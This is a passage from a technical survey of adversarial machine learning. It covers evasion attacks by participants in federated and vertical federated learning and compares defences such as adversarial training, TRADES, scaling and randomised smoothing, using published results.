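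Across all nine attacks and both datasets, secrecy helped in 11 of 18 cases, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the attack, secrecy helped by 0.18 points on ImageNet and gave no benefit on CIFAR-10. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that revealing whether a model has a defence can harm security. They are correct, but the harm is very small unless the attacker would otherwise have guessed badly.

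Even the 0.34 points depend on how errors are counted. The error rates include mistakes that the models make without any attack, and undefended models make 4.12 points fewer of these. If we count only the errors that VNI-FGSM adds, the defended model does better against either surrogate. Attacks built on the undefended surrogate add 1.67 points to the defended model's error rate and 33.94 to the undefended model's, while attacks built on the defended surrogate add 8.07 and 10.62. By that count, the company should always use the defended model, and hiding the choice gains it nothing. The same is true for five of the six attacks against which secrecy had helped on ImageNet.

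The game assumes that an attacker has altered every input, so it may understate how much ordinary mistakes matter to a company. If the choice is public and all errors count equally, the undefended model makes fewer errors in total when attackers alter less than about 16% of the inputs.

The simultaneous game also fits Kerckhoffs's rule fairly well. The company could publish the exact probability of 21.5% without helping the attacker, because at that probability both surrogates give the attacker the same error rate. Only the result of the random draw has to stay secret, and the company can draw again if the result leaks. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that mixing several defences might help much more than switching a single one on and off, but they did not test this.

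## What participants in federated learning know

In federated averaging, the server sends the current parameters to every client at the start of each round, so a company can't keep the model's defence secret from them. The software that clients use to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters can also compute the gradient with respect to the input, with very little extra work. A dishonest client therefore has everything it needs for a white-box attack. It can follow the training protocol exactly and make adversarial examples later on its own machine, where the server can't see it. Encrypting clients' uploads doesn't prevent this, because the attacker uses the parameters it downloads.

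*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz and colleagues) estimates that a phone deployment can send copies of the model to millions of devices. One dishonest client is enough for an evasion attack, but poisoning usually takes more. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) notes that published poisoning attacks often assume control of 10 to 25% of all clients, which would mean millions of devices for a popular phone keyboard.

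A phone that joins a single round of training receives only that round's parameters. Later training changes the model, so the phone's copy becomes a surrogate for the finished one, though probably a very good one. If the finished model runs on users' phones, anyone who installs the app can try to extract it, so taking part in training adds little. Taking part gives an attacker the most advantage when only the participants have the finished model, as might happen in a group of hospitals or banks.

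### Shared, personalised and local models

Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, compare an internal attacker, who takes part in the training, with an external attacker, who does not. What the internal attacker knows depends on how the clients train:

| Attacker | One shared model | Personalised models | Purely local models |
|---|---|---|---|
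| Internal | white-box | grey-box | black-box |
| External | black-box | black-box | black-box |

When models are purely local, each client trains alone on its own data. An internal attacker then has only its own model, trained for the same task, to use as a surrogate.

The personalised method in the comparison is FedEM. It assumes that every client's data are a mixture of a few underlying distributions, three in these experiments. The clients jointly train one component model $h_m$ for each distribution, and client $c$ combines them with its own weights:

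$$h_c(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{3} \pi_{c,m} \, h_m(x)$$

The server averages each of the three components across clients and sends the averages back. So the grey-box attacker has every component and lacks only the victim's weights $\pi_{c,m}$. The three weights add up to 1, so the attacker has only two unknowns.

Kim and colleagues' basic attack doesn't exploit this. The attacker makes the adversarial example on its own mixture and hopes that it transfers. The attack on FedEM grew stronger with each additional attacker, up to three, when attackers with data from different distributions averaged their changes. A single client holds all three components, so it could probably do something similar. The results for the basic attack may therefore make personalised models look safer than they are.

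### Accuracy under internal and external attack

Kim and colleagues divided three datasets (CIFAR-10, CelebA and Fake News) among 40 clients so that each client's data had a different distribution. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, which they sorted into 16 classes by combining four yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the person wears glasses. The Fake News task is to tell false articles from real ones, using a vector that the language model BERT computes from the text. None of the models had a defence. Every client attacked every other client with ten steps of PGD and an $L_2$ budget of 4.5.

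| Dataset | Training | No attack | Internal attack | External attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | shared | 93% | 0% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10 | personalised | 76% | 13% | 21% |
| CIFAR-10 | local | 38% | 33% | 38% |
| CelebA | shared | 78% | 0% | 13% |
| CelebA | personalised | 81% | 13% | 26% |
| CelebA | local | 61% | 37% | 34% |
| Fake News | shared | 61% | 0% | 25% |
| Fake News | personalised | 76% | 26% | 48% |
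| Fake News | local | 79% | 23% | 48% |

On CIFAR-10, the local models lose the least accuracy to an internal attack, only five percentage points, but they already misclassify about 62% of unaltered images. If an internal attacker alters a share $a$ of all inputs, accuracy is $0.93(1-a)$ for the shared model, $0.76 - 0.63a$ for the personalised models and $0.38 - 0.05a$ for the local models. The shared model is therefore the most accurate until the attacker alters about 57% of inputs. The personalised models are best between 57% and 66%, and the local models above that. A company might still prefer the local models even below 66% if a successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

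Even the five-point drop may not be entirely due to the attack. Kim and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy on the victim's data, but accuracy under attack on examples made from the attacker's data. A local model trained on one client's mix of classes would probably do worse on another client's pictures even if nobody had altered them.

Kim and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, which is clearest on CIFAR-10. They treat Fake News as an exception; there, the shared model was worse than the local models on all three measures. On CelebA, the personalised models slightly outperformed the shared one even without an attack. The benefit of separate models also nearly disappears on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. With 50 clients, internal attacks on that dataset reduced accuracy from 29% to 4% for the local models, from 34% to 3% for the personalised models and from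 31% to 1% for the shared model.

On CelebA, the personalised models' accuracy under internal attack averaged 13% with a standard deviation of 20 points, so some clients' models must have been much more robust than others. Kim and colleagues also measured the distance between clients' decision boundaries along adversarial directions. On CIFAR-10, it averaged 0 for the shared model, 4.5 for personalised models and 24.0 for local ones. The clients' gradients also diverged least for the shared model and most for local ones.

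Internal attacks also transferred less well when clients continued to train the finished shared model on their own data, but the models eventually overfitted and became less accurate on ordinary inputs. Making the clients' data more alike helped the attacker against FedEM. It also reduced FedEM's accuracy on ordinary inputs, because there was less to gain from personalisation.

### Why the insider's advantage varies

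For the shared model, being an insider gained the attacker two points on CIFAR-10, 13 on CelebA and 25 on Fake News. Kim and colleagues don't explain the difference. The most likely reason is that the CIFAR-10 attack was so strong that it worked without inside knowledge. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an $L_2$ change of 4.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image is about 21/255 per value, well above the usual limit of 8/255. The CelebA images have 50 by 50 pixels, so the same $L_2$ change is only about 13/255 per value. With a smaller limit on the change, insiders would probably have had a larger advantage on CIFAR-10 too.

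On Fake News the attack may not have reached its budget at all. The standard BERT model gives a vector of 768 numbers, and ten steps of 0.01 can change each by at most 0.1, for a total $L_2$ change of at most 2.8. That was enough to reduce the shared model's accuracy to zero when the attacker had the true gradient, but a less accurate gradient leaves more examples short of the boundary. (The attack changes BERT's vector directly. A real attacker would have to find an article that produces the altered vector, which is harder.)

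The external attacker in these tests also had an unusually good surrogate, a second shared model trained by federated averaging from a different random seed. Few outsiders could run a copy of the whole federation. An outsider with less data or a different architecture would probably do worse, which would widen the gap between insiders and outsiders.

### How much protection different data gives

Since internal attacks work better between similar models, clients with very different data might be partly safe from one another. Xiong and colleagues tried to prove a relation between how much clients' data differ and how well attacks transfer between them. They study FedProx, a variant of federated averaging that penalises each client for moving far from the broadcast parameters $w^t$. The attacker makes an adversarial example $x'$ on its own locally trained model and sends it to a victim that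 trained from the same $w^t$ on different data. They measure transfer by the difference between the two models' losses on $x'$. If the difference is small and the example fools the attacker's model, it will probably fool the victim's.

The proof follows the two models as they move apart. Let $p_k(c)$ be the share of class $c$ in client $k$'s data, and $G_c(w)$ the average gradient over examples of that class. One local training step is

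$$w_k \leftarrow w_k - \eta \left[ \sum_c p_k(c) \, G_c(w_k) + \mu (w_k - w^t) \right]$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\mu$ the strength of the penalty. The proof assumes that moving the parameters by one unit changes the loss by at most $\iota$ and each class gradient by at most $\gamma$. No class gradient is larger than $G_{\max}$. If $d_j$ is the distance between the attacker's parameters and the victim's after $j$ steps, then

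$$d_{j+1} \le b \, d_j + \eta \, G_{\max} D, \qquad b = 1 - \eta\mu + \eta\gamma, \qquad D = \sum_c |p_V(c) - p_A(c)|$$

The first term is the existing distance, stretched or shrunk by the step. The second is the new distance that comes from the different mix of labels. Both clients start from $w^t$, so $d_0 = 0$, and after $m$ steps

$$|\ell_A(x') - \ell_V(x')| \le \iota \, \eta \, G_{\max} \, D \sum_{l=0}^{m-1} b^l$$

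The theorem in the paper differs from this in two places, and both look like mistakes. Its label term is $\|\sum_c p_V(c) - p_A(c)\|$. Each client's class shares add up to 1, so this term is zero for every pair of clients. If the attacker's data is 90% cats and 10% dogs and the victim's is the reverse, the term is 0, but the sum of absolute differences is 1.6. The error arose when Xiong and colleagues wrote the gradient without its class index and then took it outside the sum. Their experiment uses the absolute differences.

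The last line of the theorem also has a plus sign between the label term and the sum of gradients, where the derivation has a product. With the plus sign and a label term of zero, the bound would give no information about how the clients' labels differ.

The corrected bound is sensible but weak. It assumes that the clients' pictures of cats are alike and that only the number of cats varies. It can also be very loose. With the paper's step size of 0.01, if $\gamma$ exceeds $\mu$ by 10, then $b = 1.1$, and after 100 local steps the sum of its powers is about 138,000. A strong FedProx penalty, with $\mu$ above $\gamma$, keeps the sum small, so the penalty that keeps training stable also helps attacks to transfer. Most importantly, the bound is an upper limit on the difference in loss, so a small value means that the attack should transfer, but a large value doesn't mean that it will fail.

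Xiong and colleagues trained two kinds of image network on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with the data either evenly mixed or skewed between clients. They ran four transfer attacks with 100 steps at an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Accuracy on ordinary images ranged from 76% to 98%. The attacks reduced the accuracy of undefended models to below 1% in all 32 combinations of dataset, network, data split and attack. Xiong and colleagues write that the attacks were slightly less effective on skewed data, but readers can't check this because the tables give all of these results only as "< 1".

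They found that the loss gap grew with the difference in labels, with rank correlations above 0.4 on one dataset and 0.5 on the other. Attacks can still succeed despite this gap, because it need not change the predicted class. If the loss is 12 on the attacker's model and 7 on the victim's, the victim still gives the correct class a probability of less than 0.1%. But the attack success rate fell sharply as the distance between the models' parameters increased. Different data therefore seem to protect clients only if training produces very different models, and the clients here trained for just one to three passes through their data after each broadcast. Both this paper and Kim and colleagues' propose defences that include adversarial training.

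### Parties that hold different features

In all of these systems, the clients have different examples with the same features, whereas in vertical federated learning they have different features of the same people. For example, a bank may know a customer's income while a payment company knows the same customer's purchases. Each runs its own model on its features and sends the output to a coordinator, and a final model turns the combined outputs into a prediction, such as a credit score. Nobody broadcasts the whole model, so a dishonest participant knows less than in federated averaging. But unlike an ordinary client, it can supply part of the input for every prediction.

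*ADI* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) studies adversarial dominating inputs, which are inputs from one party that fix the joint prediction almost regardless of what the other party supplies. They can exist in logistic regression, for example, because each party's features add to a shared score. Suppose the bank's part of the score always lies between −3 and 3. If the payment company pushes its own part to 8, the total is at least 5, and the model predicts approval with a probability above 99% whatever the bank knows about the customer. The attacker may gain both the prediction it wants and a larger payment, because these systems often pay each party according to how much its data influenced the prediction.

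Pang and colleagues count an input as dominating if it produces the attacker's chosen label with at least 95% of the other party's test inputs. To find one, the attacker takes a small sample of the other party's inputs and repeatedly changes its own input to make the chosen label more likely and reduce the other party's influence. Twenty samples were enough for handwritten digits. If the other party is a bank, the attacker could get such samples from a few cooperative customers who tell it what data they have given the bank. If the attacker doesn't have the other party's model, it estimates gradients by finite differences.

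The table shows the share of its inputs that the attacker could turn into dominating inputs while keeping each feature's change within a limit based on that feature's normal variation. In MNIST (the handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, each party had half of every picture. In NUS-WIDE, the attacker had image features and the other party had text.

| Dataset | No attack | White-box | Black-box with sample inputs | Black-box with input ranges only |
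|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUS-WIDE | 0% | 42.8% | 40.0% | 14.9% |
| Credit records | 25.0% | 87.6% | 54.1% | 54.0% |
| Vehicle shapes | 0.9% | 87.9% | 87.1% | 57.2% |
| MNIST | 0.9% | 34.5% | 33.9% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.6% | 98.9% | 91.3% | 69.3% |

On four of the five datasets, gradients from the other party's model added less than 8 percentage points, while real samples of that party's data added 18 to 30. On the fifth, a set of credit records, gradients added 33 points and samples almost nothing. A participant in a vertical system therefore often doesn't need the other party's parameters if it knows what that party's data look like.

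Ordinary adversarial examples are a poor substitute for dominating inputs because each is made for one input from the other party. FGSM examples dominated in only 0.2% of cases on MNIST. Standard adversarial training was a poor defence, as the white-box attack still succeeded 97.9% of the time on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning the model on known dominating inputs stopped 64% of them on MNIST and 94% on CIFAR-10, but Pang and colleagues doubt that this would prevent new ones.

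An outsider can attack a vertical federated learning system by intercepting its messages. Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning*, assume an attacker who knows nothing about the models or the test data, but can alter what a limited number of clients send and see the resulting probabilities. The attacker estimates gradients with NES and must also learn which clients to corrupt. If the attacker can corrupt three of 100 clients, there are 161,700 possible sets. Yao and colleagues treat each set as a slot machine with an unknown payout. The attacker tries sets in proportion to how promising they look, and mostly ignores any set whose best results so far fall short of the leading set's average. In their tests, this method found the best set faster than the alternatives.

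The victim can also check its partners' work. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which one party trains a surrogate of the final model and adds the same noise to its data and its own model for every prediction. This lowered accuracy by 34.49% on average, and existing detectors did little better than guessing. The proposed defense recomputes a random sample of the party's outputs using a secure enclave, after checking that the data and model match the versions on record. The paper reports a 99.99% chance of catching a party that tampers with more than 5.4% of predictions.

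That figure is plausible for random checks. If a party tampers with 5.4% of predictions, the chance that $s$ checks all miss is $0.946^s$, which drops below 0.01% at 166 checks. But a party that wants to approve a few bad loans doesn't need to tamper that often. If it alters one prediction in a thousand, 166 checks have only a 15% chance of catching it. Comparing data with the recorded version also can't reveal data that were false when the party recorded them.

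### Combining clients' predictions

Clients can also keep their models private. In federated inference, each client trains its own model, and a server sends every query to all the clients and combines the probabilities they return. *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani et al., 2025) studies the case where up to $f$ of the $n$ clients return arbitrary probabilities. The server's method of combining answers is itself a classifier that takes the clients' answers as input, so manipulating those answers is an evasion attack on that classifier, even though the original query is unchanged. The perturbation budget is the number of dishonest clients, and each of their answers must still be a valid set of probabilities.

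A simple defence is the trimmed mean, which drops the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest probabilities for each class and averages the rest. Suppose four honest clients give class A probabilities of 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, with the remainder on class B, and a fifth client gives B a probability of 1. The plain average for A is 0.48, so B wins. With $f = 1$, the trimmed mean for A is $(0.6 + 0.6 + 0.5)/3 \approx 0.57$, so A wins.

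Dhasade and colleagues prove that the trimmed mean picks the same class as the average of the honest answers whenever the leading class is far enough ahead:

$$\text{margin} > 2\sigma\left(\frac{\sqrt{6fn}}{n-2f} + \sqrt{\frac{f}{n-f}}\right)$$

The margin is the leading class's advantage over the second in the honest average, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the clients' honest probabilities for the class they disagree on most. The margin must exceed about $1.9\sigma$ if one of 17 clients lies, and $5.6\sigma$ if four do. With four lying clients and $\sigma = 0.1$, the leading class must be 56 percentage points ahead, so the guarantee covers only queries on which the honest clients largely agree.

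Differences between the clients' data therefore help the attacker here. On CIFAR-100, with four of the 17 clients malicious, making the data more skewed lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy from 80.1% to 74.0% without an attack and from 54.1% to 32.5% under the worst attack.

Dhasade and colleagues' own defence replaces the average with a small neural network called a DeepSet, which transforms each client's answer, averages the results and computes a prediction from that average. The order of the answers makes no difference, so training only has to cover which clients lie. For four liars among 17 clients, there are 2,380 possible groups, compared with 57,120 if order mattered. For each batch, the researchers sample 300 of the possible choices, replace the chosen clients' answers with the most harmful ones they can find in 50 gradient steps, and train the network to predict correctly anyway.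 After training, they replace the network's internal average with a trimmed mean. On CIFAR-100, training the DeepSet this way took about an hour and a half instead of less than two minutes.

The attacks differ in what the liars know. The weakest liar puts all its probability on its own second choice. A better informed one uses the second choice of the group as a whole, and the strongest follows the gradients of the server's method, which also requires the honest clients' answers. On CIFAR-100 with moderately skewed data, accuracy fell with each step up in knowledge:

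| What the liars use | Plain average | Trimmed mean | DeepSet with trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liars | 80.0% | 77.8% | 79.6% |
| Their own second choice | 72.8% | 71.5% | 74.7% |
| The group's second choice | 56.0% | 60.8% | 63.7% |
| Gradients of the server's method | 39.2% | 44.9% | 49.6% |

A real client would usually see only its own answer, so the last row is close to a worst case. Keeping the other clients' answers private would make that attack much harder, whichever method the server uses.

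Across three datasets, the DeepSet defence raised accuracy under the worst attack by 4.7 to 22.2 points over the best simple method. The largest gain, on a set of news articles, is the least certain. On that dataset, the defended system kept 83.2% accuracy against the gradient attack but only 77.5% against a simple attack in which the lying participants all vote for the class least like the leading one. The gradient attack could have produced the same votes but failed to find them. Tripling its steps made no difference, as would be expected if it gets stuck at a local optimum. The defence had been trained on attacks of the same kind, and a differently designed gradient attack might bring accuracy below 77.5%.

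## Training models to withstand attack

Dhasade and colleagues' DeepSet became harder to manipulate because they had trained it on simulated liars. Adversarial training does the same for evasion attacks. The developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to give the right answers on the results. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a minimisation over the parameters $w$ of a maximisation over the change $\delta$:

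$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(f_w(x+\delta), y)\right]$$

The maximisation is the problem a white-box attacker tries to solve. The minimisation is ordinary training, except that it uses the highest loss an attacker can cause on each example within the budget.

### One training step

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use typical settings for CIFAR-10, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. One step of training works like this:

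1. Take a batch of images and change each one at random within the budget.
2. Run ten steps of PGD against the current model, moving each pixel value by 2/255 per step. The parameters stay fixed.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss on the altered images with respect to the parameters, and update the parameters.
4. Discard the altered images, because the updated model has different weak points.

Each adversarial training step computes eleven gradients instead of the usual one. Bartoldson and colleagues put the compute required at nine times that of an ordinary step. The factor is below eleven because the attack needs gradients only for the input, which take less compute.

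Step 3 treats the altered images as fixed, although they depend on the parameters. This gives the right gradient if PGD has found the true maximum. If it hasn't, training lowers the loss only on the examples PGD can find, and the model can reduce that loss by masking its gradients. Adversarial training on thermometer encoding had this problem.

The attack doesn't have to be strong throughout training. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) start with one-step attacks on shrunken images and finish with a short stage of three-step attacks on full-sized ones. For an ImageNet transformer, shrinking the images cut the computation by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy by 2 points. Using one attack step instead of three in the first stage halved the remaining computation without reducing robustness.

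### The loss of ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on unaltered inputs. A small example shows why. Suppose one feature is always 1 or −1 and has the right sign 90% of the time. Another 1,000 features each have a mean of 0.1 in the direction of the right class, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. A model that adds up these weak features is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.2 can shift all their means to 0.1 in the wrong direction, which reduces accuracy to 0.1%. The same attacker can only move the strong feature from 1 to 0.8, which doesn't change its sign. A model that uses only the strong feature is therefore right 90% of the time, with or without an attack.

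*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss for the models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defended image classifiers with AutoAttack. The table compares defended models with ordinary ones of exactly the same architecture.

| Dataset | Norm and budget | Defended models | Average loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 41 | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10 | $L_2$, 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 points |
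| CIFAR-100 | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 10 | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | $L_\infty$, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points |

The true loss of accuracy from defending a model may be larger, because about a quarter of the leaderboard's defended models for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had extra training data, and the ImageNet baselines were trained with an older recipe that has since been improved on.

Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on naturally altered images as well as on ordinary ones. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) compared 55 ImageNet models in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* and found that, for a given architecture, adversarial training lowered accuracy on most test sets with natural changes, such as unusual viewpoints or artistic renderings. A company whose cameras encounter bad weather more often than attacks could therefore end up with a less reliable system.

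### TRADES

Developers can choose how much ordinary accuracy to give up. The usual method is TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\ell(f_w(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\left(f_w(x) \,\|\, f_w(x+\delta)\right)\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered input. The second measures how far an attacker can move the model's prediction, whether or not that prediction was right. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ. The constant $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms.

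Suppose two models each choose between two classes. The first gives the right class a probability of 0.9 on an unaltered image and 0.6 under attack. The second gives it 0.8 and 0.7. Their ordinary losses are 0.105 and 0.223, and their divergences are 0.226 and 0.026. The TRADES loss is therefore lower for the first model when $\beta$ is below about 0.6 and lower for the second when $\beta$ is above that. Bartoldson and colleagues used $\beta = 5$, which puts heavy weight on stability.

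Changing $\beta$ shifts the balance between ordinary and robust accuracy but doesn't remove the trade-off. Newer methods ease it slightly. *Generalist++* (2025), for example, raised a ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy on ImageNet from 64.02% to 65.48% and its robust accuracy by 0.92 points.

### More data and larger models

The large gains in robust accuracy have come from scale. In 2019 one of the better CIFAR-10 models, which used extra unlabelled images, had a robust accuracy of 59.53% against perturbations of up to 8/255. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers began to generate more. Wang, Pang and colleagues showed in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* that training on images from a better generator makes models more robust, and reached 70.69%. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million generated images and reached about 74%.

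On ImageNet, Wang, Li and colleagues used real images from the web. The table shows how their method, AdvXL, performed with larger models and datasets. Robust accuracy is measured against 20 steps of PGD at an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255, and the models range from ViT-B (smallest) to ViT-H.

| Model | Largest training set | Relative computation | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
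| ViT-B | 1.3 million images | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | 1.3 million | 3 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | 1.3 million | 11 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | 13 million | 3 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-H | 13 million | 16 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | 400 million | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | 1.3 billion | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

With the smallest dataset, going from ViT-L to ViT-H more than tripled the computation and raised robust accuracy by 0.2 points. Switching ViT-L to the 13-million-image dataset raised it by 1.4 points without any extra computation. Large models therefore seem to need varied data to benefit much from their size. Ordinary accuracy rose along with robust accuracy, so the trade-off between them applies to a given model and dataset, and changing the model or dataset can improve both.

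Architecture also affects robustness. Liu and colleagues got better results from transformers than from convolutional networks. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) improved robustness by using a few convolutional layers instead of the layer that cuts the image into patches. In AdvXL's tests, however, a convolutional network led at small scale but fell behind at larger scale.

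### Where the gains might stop

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on generated datasets of different sizes and qualities, and fitted the loss with

$$L = \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. $B$ and $E$ depend on how realistic the images are. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and dataset. Even with perfectly realistic images, the fit predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%. Getting there would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs current in 2024. That is nearly a billion times what their best model used.

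They then showed people the altered images that had fooled that model, and estimated that humans would also score about 90% on the full set. On the remaining 10%, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. If that estimate is right, about 10 of the 26 points that the best model loses are not real mistakes, and the benchmark makes the problem look further from solved than it is. The human study was small, so the exact share is uncertain.

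The forecast is also shaky because it spans nine orders of magnitude, and it covers only one kind of network on tiny images. Wang, Li and colleagues saw no levelling off on ImageNet after training on 5 billion samples. The gains on CIFAR-10 may be partly inflated. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues raise the possibility that generated training images resemble the test images closely enough to give models an unfair advantage.

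Attackers can also use more computation. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* reports that extra computation for language models has so far helped attacks more than it has helped adversarial training, although larger models might eventually favour the defender.

### The best results in late 2026

These are the highest robust accuracies under AutoAttack for which both norm and budget are clear:

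| Dataset | Method | Norm and budget | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MeanSparse | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | MeanSparse | $L_2$, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | MeanSparse | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | AdvXL | $L_\infty$, 4/255 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, report a slightly higher 71.54% on ImageNet, presumably at the same standard budget.

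I would treat the MeanSparse figures with some caution. The method takes an adversarially trained network and replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself. This blocks small disturbances, but it also blocks gradients. According to RobustBench, an attack adapted to MeanSparse lowered its robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 44.78% to 42.25%, slightly below the 42.66% of the underlying network without MeanSparse. The CIFAR-10 record could fall in the same way, so I would trust Bartoldson and colleagues' 74% more.

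An attacker with full access to AdvXL still fools it on about 15% of the ImageNet images it would otherwise classify correctly. This is much better than undefended networks, which fail on nearly all of them, but still far too many for a system that attackers can attack repeatedly.

The figures also cover only small changes to ordinary photographs. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make pictures on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed, then asked people which was right. Each classifier in a pair matched people's answers about half the time, but the average had to be half because exactly one of the two can match each answer. The results for 17 other robust models are more informative. These models agreed with people on 67.3% of answers, while people agreed with one another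 on 81.3%. An attacker who doesn't have to stay close to an existing photograph therefore still has many ways to fool robust models.

### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training gives no guarantee against attacks that nobody has tried. Randomised smoothing does, by changing how the classifier answers. It runs the original classifier on many copies of the input, adds fresh normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, and outputs the most common answer. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the original classifier assigns a noisy copy to the leading class, $A$. If $p_A$ is above one half, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change with an $L_2$ norm below

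$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can alter the smoothed answer. $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The proof works because moving the input by a distance $r$ only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so the old and new clouds overlap. In the worst case, the original classifier's boundary is flat and perpendicular to the move. The probability of $A$ is then $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma)$, which falls to one half at $r = R$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.99$, the radius is $0.5 \times 2.33 = 1.16$. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows, because the proof covers every change within that radius.

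The guarantee is narrower than it may sound:

- It covers $L_2$ changes. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 4/255 gives an $L_2$ norm of 6.1, far outside the radius. A radius of 1.16 covers all $L_\infty$ changes only up to about 0.8/255.
- It promises that the answer stays the same, which is no help if the answer was wrong to begin with.
- The defender has to estimate $p_A$ by sampling, so there is a small chance that the certificate is false. Even if 100,000 copies all give the same class, 99.9% confidence supports only $p_A \ge 0.99993$, or a radius of 1.9. A larger radius takes more noise, which makes the pictures harder to classify.

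The sampling that smoothing requires is slow. Khan and colleagues cite a classifier that compares inputs with stored prototypes and can certify a whole test set in roughly the time smoothing takes for one CIFAR-10 image. Prototypes work poorly on raw pixels, so developers put a deep network in front of them. If that network never stretches the distance between two inputs by more than a factor $L$, and the prototype classifier tolerates a change of $\epsilon$ in its input, the whole system tolerates a change of $\epsilon/L$. Proving a useful $L$ for a large network is difficult. Khan and colleagues enforce this limit only at randomly sampled points, so the robustness they report is measured, not guaranteed.

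### Purifying the input

Purification tries to remove the attacker's changes before the model sees the image. PixelDefend, an early example, lost most of its accuracy under Athalye and colleagues' attack. Newer methods add noise and then use a diffusion model to remove it. Their randomness and long computation can both mask gradients. RobustBench warns that defences with random components or optimisation loops often only hinder gradient-based attacks, unless they come with a proof of robustness. A purifier's score under a standard attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness until someone has attacked the purifier and classifier together.

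### Attackers without the parameters

An attacker with full access to a model can run every attack that a less informed attacker can. At the same budget, the model's accuracy against the less informed attacker is therefore at least as high as its true robust accuracy against the one with full access. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on that true value, but Djilani and colleagues found that robustness to AutoAttack generally predicts robustness to black-box attacks.

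The reverse doesn't hold. A model can resist one kind of black-box attack and remain wide open to another, as Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, showed by changing ordinary training settings. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them at an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The transfer attack used ten surrogates, and the query attack was Square Attack with 500 queries. The first four rows differ only in the learning rate, the size of each training step:

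| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Under transfer attack | Under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| Learning rate 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| Learning rate 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| Learning rate 0.1 (default) | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| Best settings for both attacks | 87% | 51% | 30% |
| Adversarial training | 86% | 69% | 68% |

Zimmer and Karame attribute the opposite trends to smoothness. Small training steps tend to end at parameters where the loss curves sharply, and the loss then also varies sharply with the input. The model's gradients align poorly with a surrogate's, so transfer attacks are less likely to succeed. But an attacker who can query the model needs only a small change to the input to cross the decision boundary. Large steps produce a smoother model, which is more robust to query attacks but more vulnerable to transfer attacks.

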